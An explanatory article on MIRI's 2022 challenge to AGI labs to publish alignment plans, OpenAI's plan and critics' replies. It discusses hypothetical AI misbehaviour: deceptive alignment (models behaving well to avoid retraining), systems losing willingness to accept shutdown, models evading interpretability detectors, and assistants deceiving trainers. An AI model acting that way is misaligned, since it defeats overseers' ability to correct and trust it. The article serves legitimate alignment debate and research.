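# MIRI's 2022 challenge to AGI laboratories to publish their alignment plans, and the replies it drew

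## What MIRI and the laboratories believed by late 2022

In December 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publicly challenged two AI companies, Anthropic and DeepMind, to publish their plans for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI had published such a plan in August, and MIRI praised it for doing so but expected the plan to fail. Researchers on both sides thought AGI might cause human extinction. They disagreed about whether it could be made safe in the usual way, by building it, watching it fail and fixing it.

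Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, and was the best-known advocate of the view that AGI would probably kill everyone. Nate Soares was its executive director, and Rob Bensinger wrote much of what it told the public. Bensinger wrote the December challenge, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, to make a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast, and Soares helped edit it. In 2019 MIRI described itself as a computer science and mathematics group that wanted to understand how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals. It sold no AI products and trained no large models.

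OpenAI, in San Francisco, had built the language model GPT-3 and released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic the year before, and it did not yet have a product on the market. DeepMind, in London, had belonged to Google since 2014 and was known for systems that played Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, a collection of posts kept by Vika Krakovna (2022), records that DeepMind was hiring for two safety groups in May 2022, an Alignment team and a Scalable Alignment team.

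### Four terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. An aligned assistant told to raise a firm's profits would not falsify the accounts, even if nobody would notice. The term concerns a system's aims and has little to do with its competence, so getting a date wrong does not make a chatbot misaligned. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) calls an AGI misaligned if it uses its intelligence to pursue goals that people would find very undesirable.

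*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. For example, a rater reads two summaries of the same article and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the model writes summaries more like the ones raters picked.

RLHF works only as well as the raters can judge. *Scalable oversight* is meant to address this limit with methods, often using AI assistants, for judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. For example, a programmer who cannot read a hundred thousand lines of machine-written code might have a second model point out the suspicious passages and then check those herself.

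With both techniques, people worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its trainers wish because doing so serves other goals it holds. It might answer every test question honestly because it has worked out that a dishonest answer would lead its developers to retrain it. In the forum version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo divided the training of an AGI into three phases with no sharp boundaries between them, and placed this problem in the middle phase. The main problem in the early phase is a reward that fails to capture what people want, and in the late phase, goals that carry over badly to new circumstances.

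### MIRI's abandoned research

From 2017, MIRI had spent several years looking for new foundations on which to build an AI that people could aim. The research did not rely on gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern machine learning models by adjusting their internal numbers a little at a time to improve their outputs. MIRI kept this work private by default, a decision explained in its *2018 Update* (2018), so outsiders never had much chance to assess it.

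In December 2020 Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Speed was part of the problem, since he thought alignment research had to be done before AGI arrived and MIRI was moving too slowly to meet that deadline. Some staff left.

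Even so, Soares wrote that MIRI's leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals it had seen from others. MIRI did not find a replacement either. When a reader of the December 2022 challenge asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger replied that it had no organizational plan for solving alignment. He said it funded ideas that offered "a tiny scrap of hope" and knew of none that offered a significant amount. He thought MIRI could consistently ask the companies for a plan it lacked itself, because a plan was crucial for whoever was trying to build AGI, and MIRI was not trying to build it.

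### Why MIRI expected alignment plans to fail

Yudkowsky gathered his reasons in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay of 43 numbered points. The same month, Soares expanded on one of them in *A central AI alignment problem*, arguing that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. The skills it learns in training will carry over to new kinds of situations, but its good behaviour will not. He expected some team's system eventually to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He called this moment the "sharp left turn" and expected it to reveal that the system's alignment had been shallow.

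His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for leaving descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which served that purpose well while nobody could reason about it. When humans became able to reason about leaving descendants, they did not adopt it as their own goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake.

Soares also proposed a mechanism, in which very different training tasks all teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and planning well, and so all push a system towards general competence. He compared this to a system sliding into a well. But competence can serve any goal, and he saw no comparable force pulling a system's goal towards the one its developers intended. Competence may even undo earlier training, since a system that plans well will take into account that it can achieve little once switched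 off.

He invented a company, OpenMind, to show how this would look from the inside. Its staff train their systems in video games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the systems keep what they learned about estimating probabilities but lose their willingness to accept shutdown.

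Good results from present-day models therefore could not reassure Soares, and he acknowledged that this was awkward. He named in advance some findings that he would not count as evidence against his theory, such as a language model's success on moral dilemmas, and he admitted that people who doubted the theory would probably go on doubting it until it was too late. He wrote that a real technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might passing certain thresholds of capability without incident, though he could not specify those thresholds. The theory may still be true, but it had only one historical case behind it and few tests that anyone could run beforehand. Nobody could have settled the matter in 2022 by pointing to an experiment, which largely explains why the two sides so often talked past each other.

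Yudkowsky did not think developers could survive a sharp left turn and learn from it. He argued that alignment has to hold on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence where misalignment would be fatal, because nobody will be left to correct the error. Given a hundred years and unlimited retries, he expected people to solve the problem as they solve other scientific problems. He also thought that staying with weak, harmless systems would not prevent disaster, since other developers would reach the dangerous level within a couple of years of the leader. Somebody would therefore have to use a powerful AGI for a *pivotal act*, MIRI's term for an action that ends the period in which any careless developer could cause a catastrophe. His example, which he said he did not actually advocate, was to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI models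 run.

MIRI's standard of success for that first try was low. Soares thought it silly to seek provable guarantees, and he followed Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

MIRI argued that developers could not determine a capable system's goals before the critical moment by observing its behaviour in training. Training rewards or penalizes outputs, and a system that shares its developers' goals can produce the same outputs as one that has only learned what they want to see. Human raters add to the problem because they err in predictable ways, and a model that learns to win their approval also learns their errors. Inspecting the model's internals might help, but Yudkowsky warned that developers who train against a detector of bad thoughts partly select for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

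In July 2022 Soares applied all this to other researchers' plans in a long post, consisting largely of imagined conversations with them that he conceded they would probably not endorse. He thought most of the plans avoided the sharp left turn or assumed it away. One group had proposed training image classifiers to request human help when their training data were ambiguous. Soares called this worth doing but could not see how it would help anyone point an AGI at a chosen goal. He was more positive about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, but expected it to solve the core problem only if it succeeded wildly. He objected to how the field directed its effort. He considered the problem "normally hard" and thought very few people were working on it. He would have begun to like the odds if some two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred unrelated attempts at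 its core.

### The case for learning from weaker systems

Many researchers at the laboratories accepted a good deal of this and still thought iteration would work. They argued that most alignment problems would show up first in systems too weak to do lasting harm, where people could study and fix them. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit, made the argument point by point in a reply to Yudkowsky. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that alignment has to hold on the first critical try, but argued that researchers could learn about alignment before then. They could already experiment on small-scale models of alignment failures, and he thought that deception in particular could be studied in advance.

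He also doubted that a system would suddenly become much more intelligent after training, because developers keep training it as its intelligence gradually rises. For the same reason, he found natural selection a poor analogy and preferred animal breeding, where people shape the outcome on purpose. He wrote that humans carefully bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely be friendly across the range of behaviour we now see, though the process might break down far beyond that range. He thought MIRI's own failures were weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because people had put so little effort into it so far.

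Part of this dispute may arise because the two sides have different kinds of AI in mind. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also sets out the opposite thesis, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It proposes that the two views can be reconciled partly by considering how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it. Christiano pictures constant supervision, whereas Soares draws his evidence from a species that had no supervision.

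DeepMind's researchers were divided. Eight members of its alignment team rated Yudkowsky's points one by one in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which Krakovna posted in August 2022. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on a precise objective does not make the system adopt that objective. They split on whether capabilities generalize further than alignment. One thought a sharp left turn was not very likely. Another asked why developers should rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations when they could train for those situations directly. On deception, several accepted that behaviour alone is a poor guide to a highly intelligent system, and one added that interpretability tools would mean developers did not have to rely on behaviour. The team mostly rejected the idea of a pivotal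 act, at least as a single action by a small group, and did not think the world needed the kind of plan Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind.

The eight respondents spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind. Their ratings probably make the two sides look closer than they were, because respondents often agreed with a statement but doubted that much danger followed from it, and a single score could not record both views.

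Even Christiano agreed with MIRI that companies could sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. He thought no existing plan had a high probability of working without a lot of iteration, and that the field would be better off with a clearer plan well in advance.

The DeepMind team also listed the questions behind its members' disagreements, including whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception. Christiano expected them to be useful well before they were catastrophically dangerous. In his view, they would propose ideas and find the flaws in them, and people would check the results, which in nearly every field is much easier than producing them. Yudkowsky did not believe that people could check the kind of work that would matter. OpenAI's August 2022 plan, which proposed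 to have AI systems help with alignment research, depended on Christiano being right.

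## OpenAI's August 2022 plan and MIRI's December challenge

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* on its website on 24 August 2022, signed by three of its researchers, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They thought existing ideas would probably be enough to build AI systems aligned well enough to speed up alignment research substantially. They also thought people and these systems could then work out together how to align an AGI, which the researchers did not claim to know.

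They called their approach iterative and empirical. OpenAI would try to align the most capable models it had, record what worked and what failed, and improve its techniques for the next models. It would share this research whenever it judged that safe, because it wanted every AGI developer to use the best techniques. The three researchers considered the question of whose wishes an AGI should follow important, but did not discuss it.

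### The three steps of the plan

OpenAI was already taking the first step, training models with RLHF. It had used the technique to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow users' instructions and their unstated expectations, such as that an answer should be true. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred the result to a model a hundred times larger that had not had this training.

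By selling access to these models, OpenAI also learned that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models, which it had not noticed on public benchmarks. The company conceded that InstructGPT was still far from fully aligned, since it sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, stated falsehoods or went along with harmful requests. OpenAI also did not expect RLHF alone to align an AGI. Its customers mostly set tasks that people could check easily, and its models were not smarter than the people checking them.

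The second step was scalable oversight, in which models help people judge the work of other models. OpenAI's main technique was *recursive reward modeling*. Researchers first train a helper model on a task that people can judge, such as summarizing one chapter of a book. Raters then use the helper's chapter summaries to judge a summary of the whole book, and researchers use their ratings to train the next model. OpenAI also wanted to use debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people split a hard question into parts and give the parts to models.

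OpenAI had some early results. It had trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. Another model browsed the web and supplied quotations and links so that people could check its facts. On simple questions, people already preferred its answers to those written by humans.

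This is encouraging but far from what the plan needs. A patient reader can check a summary against the original text without help, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that nobody can check alone. The 50% increase in flaws found also doesn't establish how many were missed. OpenAI was aware of the gap and was assembling a set of programming tasks that people could not judge reliably without help.

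The third step was to have AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable models became, and thought one would be very hard to find. It proposed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can. Such systems would gradually take over inventing and testing new techniques, while human researchers spent more of their time reviewing the results. OpenAI hoped eventually to hand over almost all of the intellectual labour, including making each generation of models better aligned than the last.

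OpenAI gave several reasons for thinking this feasible. Like Christiano, it believed that people can evaluate alignment research much more easily than they can produce it, especially with AI assistance. It also argued that a research assistant needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that such a system should be easier to align than a general-purpose one or one much smarter than people. OpenAI considered language models good candidates because they have learned a great deal about human values from the internet and, immediately after their initial training, do not act independently or pursue their own goals. Much alignment research consists of writing text or code, so the assistant would not need unrestricted internet access. The models of 2022 were not good enough for the job, and OpenAI did not know when later models would be.

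### The limits that OpenAI admitted

OpenAI ended the plan with a list of ways it might fail. It acknowledged that it was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness (whether a model keeps behaving well under unusual or hostile conditions). It also warned that using AI to assist with evaluation could amplify small faults in the assistant. If the assistant regularly overlooks one kind of security hole, for example, raters who rely on it will approve code that contains the hole, and the next model, trained on their approvals, will write more of it.

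Two other admissions bear on MIRI's argument. OpenAI expected the transition from present models to AGI to be fairly continuous, but conceded that if there were a major discontinuity, most of the lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. That is close to what Soares had predicted. OpenAI also allowed that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with giving a model the right training signal, the subject of most of the plan, but maintained that developers would need such a signal anyway.

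OpenAI's last and most serious admission was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case its own systems would not be much help.

The plan therefore depends on models becoming useful for alignment research well before they become dangerous, as Christiano expected. If they do, researchers can work with imperfectly aligned assistants, catch their mistakes and build better ones. If the danger comes first, researchers have to align the assistant properly before they can safely use it, without the techniques it was supposed to invent. OpenAI's arguments about narrow systems and language models were reasons to expect usefulness to come first, but in 2022 nobody had a model good enough to test this by measurement.

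In March 2022, Leike had acknowledged a further risk that is not on the August list. In a post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he wrote that a system able to do alignment research might closely resemble one that speeds up AI progress in general even more. The daily work of empirical alignment research is much like that of other machine learning research. By the time an AI could contribute much to alignment, AI might already be automating work on making models more powerful. Researchers could then have very little time to use models for alignment, even if the models became useful before they became dangerous.

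### What MIRI asked of Anthropic and DeepMind

MIRI's challenge followed at the start of December. Bensinger opened it by expressing Yudkowsky and Soares's "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish, and described the method they disagreed with as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". He gave no argument against the method. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing one, but they wanted readers to try first, hoping their own critique would prove unnecessary.

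Bensinger addressed Anthropic and DeepMind because they were the other major AGI developers that had publicly expressed concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He asked each company to come up with an alignment plan, write it up and announce it as its current plan. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky's impression was that "they don't have a plan at all", not that either company was hiding one that was better or worse than OpenAI's.

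In a footnote, Soares made the milder guess that individuals at the two companies had plans, or pieces of plans, but that the companies had not settled on one because their staff disagreed about the best approach. If so, he thought, it would be even more useful to pick a plan soon and to document the main disagreements now.

MIRI did not expect events to follow any plan exactly, but Bensinger argued that writing one makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts between them. A written plan also helps when circumstances change. For example, a company might test its models for dangerous abilities every six months because it assumes that such abilities emerge slowly. If one model then improves abruptly, anyone who has read the plan can see that the testing schedule has to change.

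In its follow-up essay of 7 December, MIRI argued that if a company publishes its plan, outside researchers can spot when it makes no sense and persuade the company to change it. Its example was OpenAI, whose founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, initially announced what MIRI considered a more obviously bad plan and changed it after criticism. MIRI offered no evidence that the criticism caused the change, which weakens the example. MIRI added that if a company ignores good counterarguments, researchers can avoid working there and join a company with a better plan, which gives companies a reason to compete over whose plan looks most sensible.

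Bensinger accepted that companies might have to leave some things vague. A detailed plan could give away insights into how to build AGI. Readers might also reject a good but strange-sounding idea if a short public document presented it without the full argument, and they might stay closed to it afterwards. But he wanted plans much more concrete than a promise to build AGI first and be especially conscientious about safety once it exists.

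MIRI's request implies four criteria for a plan, though MIRI did not list them. The organization has to adopt the plan as its own, so opinions gathered from its staff, like the DeepMind team's ratings in August, do not count. The plan has to state the assumptions on which its success depends. If the organization expects to learn something important later, the plan should say what it will do depending on what it learns. The plan also has to describe actual steps, because anyone can promise good intentions and they give critics nothing specific to evaluate.

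OpenAI's document meets some of these conditions better than others. It describes specific techniques and their results, and states its assumptions unusually openly, but it includes few contingencies. OpenAI wrote that its systems might prove too dangerous to help with alignment, but did not say how it would find out or what it would do then. It also said little about what anyone would do with an aligned AGI, although Bensinger told a reader that a developer needs a plan for deployment as well as for alignment. MIRI praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all, but the plan was incomplete by a strict reading of these conditions.

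### The dispute over drafts

Bensinger said in the same footnote that MIRI had not shown a draft to any of the three companies, so the information might be mistaken or out of date. He added that he hoped it was completely wrong. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where he also posted the challenge, a reader asked why he had not just checked. The reader thought that checking would have been more polite and probably better tactics.

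Another commenter defended him, having concluded from many interviews with people who post on such forums that expecting writers to clear drafts with the organizations they discuss makes writing two or three times as much work, and that this had already kept people from saying important things. Bensinger agreed. He said MIRI had often sent the companies drafts and would gladly do so again if they asked, but he did not want this to become a requirement, because some people with good criticisms find it intimidating to email an organization or do not know whom to write to. He hoped that if established figures shared unfinished thoughts and accepted correction in public, others would feel free to do the same.

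A critic replied that MIRI was a poor example of a nervous outsider. The critic argued that people in this community took MIRI seriously whatever it wrote, so its flawed criticisms could discourage less prominent people who disagreed with it. If MIRI wanted more open discussion, the critic suggested, it could look for promising work by unknown writers and point out its value. The critic added that MIRI's staff were paid for their time and could have contacted the companies quickly, and thought most readers could not have done so themselves. Bensinger was not sure about that, and suspected that many regular commenters could get an answer from the companies with a few emails.

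He asked what a private exchange would have added. The critic replied that it would be very surprising if DeepMind or Anthropic had done hardly any strategic thinking, and much less surprising if they lacked a consensus or a clear document. In the likelier case, the critic said, the post was somewhat misleading. The critic added that if one of the companies had written something down, readers would have benefited from learning that it existed.

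Bensinger answered that polished, privately reviewed writing tends to replace people's real reasons with more respectable ones and to drift towards what everyone else already believes. He thought that alignment research, as a young field, depended heavily on intuitions that people could not yet defend properly, so they had to be willing to voice them. He offered to publicize any reply from the companies and to edit the post, and said readers should trust MIRI less if it had guessed wrong.

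This is a reasonable defence of publishing unpolished opinions. It works less well for the claim at issue, because whether a company has a plan is a factual question that its staff could have answered. Still, checking would not have changed MIRI's request much, because MIRI wanted public plans, and a private assurance that one existed would have given outsiders nothing to examine.

### MIRI's own advice and the pivotal act

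Readers also asked what MIRI's plan was, and Bensinger admitted that it had none for solving alignment. One commenter objected that MIRI wanted to see a safe AGI built, so it mattered how MIRI thought this could happen, or what it would do if someone else was about to build an unsafe one. Another answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had published far more about how one might build a safe AGI than any of the companies building AGI.

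Bensinger's picture of MIRI was similar to Soares's guess about the companies. He described researchers who each pursued whatever directions they thought best. If an idea ever showed significant promise, he expected MIRI to commit all its resources to it, as it had done from 2017 to 2020.

Bensinger was more definite about what the companies should do. He recommended that groups at the frontier of AI aim for a pivotal act and choose, from all the acts that would end the period of acute danger, the one that is easiest to align an AI to perform. Following Yudkowsky, he thought this was probably the act that requires the least thinking ability from the AI.

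The reasoning is that every increase in an AI's power adds some danger, so the first AGI should do as little as possible beyond stopping the next one from destroying the world. "As little as possible" refers to the AI's thinking, so an action with dramatic physical effects may be the safer choice if the AI can carry it out while thinking about only a few subjects. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI whose designers let it build molecular machines but keep it from modelling human minds in any detail. It would have enormous physical power but be poorly equipped to manipulate anyone. He also suggested that designers confine an AI's routine planning to one subject at a time. Its programmers would be able to see when it needed to search for strategies across all subjects at once, would have to approve the search, and would check the results before the AI continued.

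Another commenter pointed out that one can believe humanity needs a pivotal act without advising the companies pushing AI forward to attempt one. Carrying out a pivotal act well would take exceptionally good judgment, and in this commenter's opinion, researchers who choose to make AI more powerful have generally shown bad judgment. MIRI was in an awkward position because it largely shared this low opinion of the companies' decisions.

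Other writers rejected the idea no matter who carried it out. According to *Pivotal act intentions*, a company does not have to plan on acting alone and by force at the last minute. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course but objects to getting the whole change from a single act by one person, institution or AI system. An institution causes harm just by being known to be willing to carry out such an act, and that harm might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act from happening. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* thought that the concept appealed to people because it replaces a messy problem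 with a tidy one, but that the tidy problem is harder. The commenter also challenged others to name past pivotal acts.

The most damaging objection, made in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, is that even if alignment were easy, a small team could never be justifiably sure enough of its work to launch a world-altering AI. A cautious team would never launch, which makes the plan pointless, and a team that did launch would be reckless. MIRI has to answer that waiting is worse. If some careless developer will otherwise destroy the world within a couple of years, a team may be right to act on odds that would normally be unacceptable. The case for a pivotal act therefore depends on the prediction that nothing else, including governments, will stop that developer.

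MIRI later turned to governments. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes a strategy in which policy and communications would likely come ahead of research, with one aim being to make an international agreement between the major governments more likely. A commenter on *What about the “Task AGI” and “pivotal act” stuff?* describes MIRI's campaign for an international ban as itself a pivotal act. This fits the definition, since a ban that held would stop careless developers. But a ban needs no AGI and many states would carry it out, so it avoids much of what the critics disliked.

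### The follow-up of 7 December

On 7 December, days after the challenge, MIRI published an essay arguing against *capabilities work*, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. Bensinger wrote most of it from Soares's notes. Soares thought that ideally the whole world would pause this work until people understood alignment better, but he did not think a global pause was realistic. He still thought that any company or researcher who stopped would help, even if nobody else followed, because each one would give humanity a little more time.

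Soares did not believe that more powerful models would lead to a solution. He granted that they can help with alignment research that many people can do in parallel, but he thought progress depended on serial work, in which each step builds on the one before and adding people saves little time. He also thought researchers already had enough models to study, since their understanding lagged far behind the systems they had. This view conflicted directly with the third step of OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's models were not yet capable enough to serve as research assistants, so the plan needed the kind of progress that Soares wanted to pause.

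Soares accepted in a footnote that researchers cannot do all alignment work before AGI, and that some trial and error with working AGI systems will be necessary. But nobody can learn from a fatal error, and he expected developers to have at most a few years once AGI arrived. That would be long enough to tie up "a dozen loose ends" in a detailed plan and far too short to invent the field from scratch. So Soares and OpenAI both expected to learn from advanced systems, but they disagreed about how much people had to understand beforehand.

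The essay recommended an easier step for companies that would not stop: they could stop publishing their capabilities research. Soares wanted this to cover even announcements that say something is possible but don't explain how. A commenter agreed that such announcements do harm, since knowing something can be done is often the first step to working out how, and Bensinger accepted the point. MIRI did not want humanity to give up AGI forever, because its leaders thought doing so would forfeit nearly all of the future's value.

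Later in the essay, Soares wrote that he liked much of OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, and was glad that Altman and others there talked to their critics. He thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all making a clearer effort on alignment than Google Brain or FAIR, the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. He put OpenAI about level with DeepMind and perhaps a little behind Anthropic, which published less. He regretted that OpenAI had not shown more interest in the research of Christiano and others, and that it had settled on using AI to solve alignment. He thought none of the companies came close to the standard for an organization fit to build AGI that Yudkowsky (2022) had set in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

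Soares still believed that OpenAI and its competitors were doing more harm than good, because the effect of bringing AGI closer outweighed everything else. MIRI was reluctant to rank companies when all of them seemed to it to have almost no chance of success, and it did not want its praise to encourage them to continue or others to join them. It had not yet explained in detail why it expected OpenAI's plan to fail, and for the moment it left readers to work that out for themselves.

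## Readers' critiques of OpenAI's plan and Jan Leike's defence

Bensinger asked readers for "unanchored" thoughts on OpenAI's plan, formed before they knew what MIRI thought of it. Yudkowsky asked anyone repeating a point they had heard from MIRI's staff, for instance at a gathering, to say so. Soares called it a chance to deprive MIRI of the annoying argument that everyone would be dead if MIRI did not keep pointing out flaws in their plans.

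MIRI wanted to know whether others would notice the same flaws it did without being prompted. It worried that if only a few people at one nonprofit could see a fatal flaw in a company's plan, everyone else would depend on those few to be looking at the right time. MIRI could not expect a clear result, because many readers had followed its work for years and Yudkowsky had published his 43 reasons for pessimism only six months earlier.

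John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, answered with links to three posts he had already written. Another commenter wrote 13 numbered points in about two hours, and deleted one at random so that nobody would think the list was complete. Akash Wasil spent about a week on a longer review, *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* (2022). More reviews followed in January 2023.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team and co-wrote the plan, thanked the commenters. On 5 December he published a fuller defence, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He did not expect it to persuade most of them but thought it would give them more to criticise.

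### Leike's case for the plan

Leike gave five reasons for optimism: recent developments had made AI look easier to align, OpenAI was aiming at a modest goal, evaluating work is easier than producing it, OpenAI could improve its methods in measurable steps, and language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research. Most of his answers to critics draw on the modest goal and the claim about evaluation.

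Until large language models arrived, Leike had pictured alignment as a search for one permanent solution, which he found daunting. He now thought people only had to build a "minimal viable product", the software term for the simplest usable version of a product. Here that meant an AI system that could do alignment research better or faster than people. Its most urgent job would be to make its successor better aligned than itself.

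Leike considered an aligned research assistant a much easier target than an aligned superintelligence. The assistant would not have to be perfectly aligned, because people could discard any work they could not check thoroughly. It would not need to act independently or keep memories between tasks. Leike also thought the *alignment tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe, would matter less, because a company can tolerate a slow, expensive research assistant internally more easily than it can sell one.

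Language models made the goal seem easier to reach. A few years earlier, researchers had expected to reach AGI by training agents from scratch in games, where they would learn to maximize a score but learn very little about people. OpenAI had pointed out in August that language models already come with a lot of knowledge about human values and do not start out as agents. Wasil agreed that this was good news but did not expect it to last, because agents are more useful, which would give companies strong reasons to turn language models into them.

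Leike supported the claim about evaluation with examples from outside AI in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Computer scientists believe that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and a customer can choose a good smartphone without knowing how to build one. In the December essay he added the example of academic research, where reviewing a paper takes a small fraction of the time it took to do the work.

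In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) found most of these examples unconvincing. He pointed out that judging a chess position takes nearly the same skill as playing well from it, and suggested that growing an apple may be easier than knowing how eating it affects one's health. He thought comparing hours was misleading, because scientists spend most of their time on practical work. Painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but almost none of the 20 hours goes into choosing the colour.

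Leike had said that reviewers agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and Mowshowitz thought this was terrible. Some arithmetic supports him. If two panels disagree about 23 papers in 100, one panel must be wrong about each of those papers, so at least 23 of their 200 verdicts are mistaken. If each panel accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time.

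Mowshowitz's more important point is that evaluation might be easy for 99% of tasks, but a deceptive AI would do its damage in the other 1%. One commenter under Bensinger's post raised a related problem, which is that an AI critic has to raise every serious objection to a piece of work, because a model in training will learn to exploit whatever the critic misses. Developers can train a critic to be thorough on tasks where they already know all the faults, but they need it most on tasks where they don't.

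Leike accepted that there were exceptions. He was unsure whether checking code is still easier than writing it if the code might be malicious and nobody dares to run it. In the comments on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, the forum page for his essay, he said he was less hopeful about philosophy, where an AI could write a charismatic manifesto that was wrong but very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the worst outcomes would require solving many new philosophical problems. The commenter who had raised the subject replied that even a few could be a big problem, and worried about an AI that matched people at everything except philosophy. The commenter suggested training systems in every kind of reasoning at once, so that researchers would notice early if one lagged.

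Paul Christiano, whose earlier argument Leike was building on, thought Leike's main points were correct but that Leike had counted some unsurprising successes as good news and left out the comparable disappointments. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Christiano also saw a dilemma in how people should evaluate an AI's work. If they approve only proposals they understand on paper, the AI becomes much less useful once it knows more than they do. If they judge it by results, they encourage it to seize control of whatever measures the results. He thought neither problem was serious yet.

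The claim about evaluation is therefore probably true in general, and it is strongest where an experiment or a formal proof can settle whether the work is good. But the plan depends on evaluation being easy enough for people to catch the errors that matter, and a rule about the average task cannot establish that.

### Learning from failure without a warning shot

The commenter who made the 13 points objected most strongly to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. They argued that OpenAI had to believe either that its plan was almost certain to work or that any failure would begin with a *warning shot*, a visible but survivable failure that shows developers an assumption was wrong. The commenter thought it suicidal to count on a warning shot. OpenAI had written that the best way to learn about AI-assisted evaluation was to build AI assistants. The commenter compared this to saying that the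 best way to learn to treat radiation sickness is to drop a nuclear bomb and study the survivors.

Wentworth replied to RLHF and to OpenAI's general attitude with his post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, which argues that building something, testing it and fixing it works only if the faults show up in the tests. Another commenter, who described how the plan might fail, thought warning shots were possible but would not bet on companies and governments taking them seriously.

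Wasil explained why sudden progress would make things worse. An assistant equivalent to an IQ of 100 might find alignment methods that work on a system with an IQ of 102 but fail on one with an IQ of 200. If the next model is already at 200, the assistant's work comes too early to be useful. Wasil did not know whether progress would be that sudden. He thought the burden of proof might normally fall on those who predict a sharp left turn, but that the stakes justified asking developers for evidence against one before they did anything irreversible.

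Leike agreed with some of this criticism. He warned readers not to get carried away by the good results so far, because AI systems were not yet smarter than people and "we're not facing the real problems yet". Years later, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quoted him as saying that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode". He also wrote that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

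If OpenAI followed that rule strictly, it would not need warning shots, because it would stop whenever it lacked proof of safety. But Leike did not say what would count as proof or who would judge it. In July 2023 Yudkowsky asked him how he would know if he was failing. According to Mowshowitz, Leike said he would watch research progress, the speed of AI development and how well GPT-5's alignment went. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI might learn nothing about a superintelligence from a well-behaved GPT-5. Leike's answer assumes that good results on one model are informative about the next, which his critics doubted.

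### Whether a useful assistant is already dangerous

OpenAI had conceded in August that the weakest models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. Several readers thought this was likely. One commenter under Bensinger's post argued that an AI has to reason well about other minds to study deception, and that a system that can do that can probably reason about its own training too. It would then have what it needs to deceive its trainers. The commenter was less sure of this than of the rest of the critique and hoped to be wrong.

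A third reader, after talking to people who worked on language models, guessed that OpenAI was counting on models that, for the next few years, could do research as well as a graduate student but were no more able to deceive than GPT-3.

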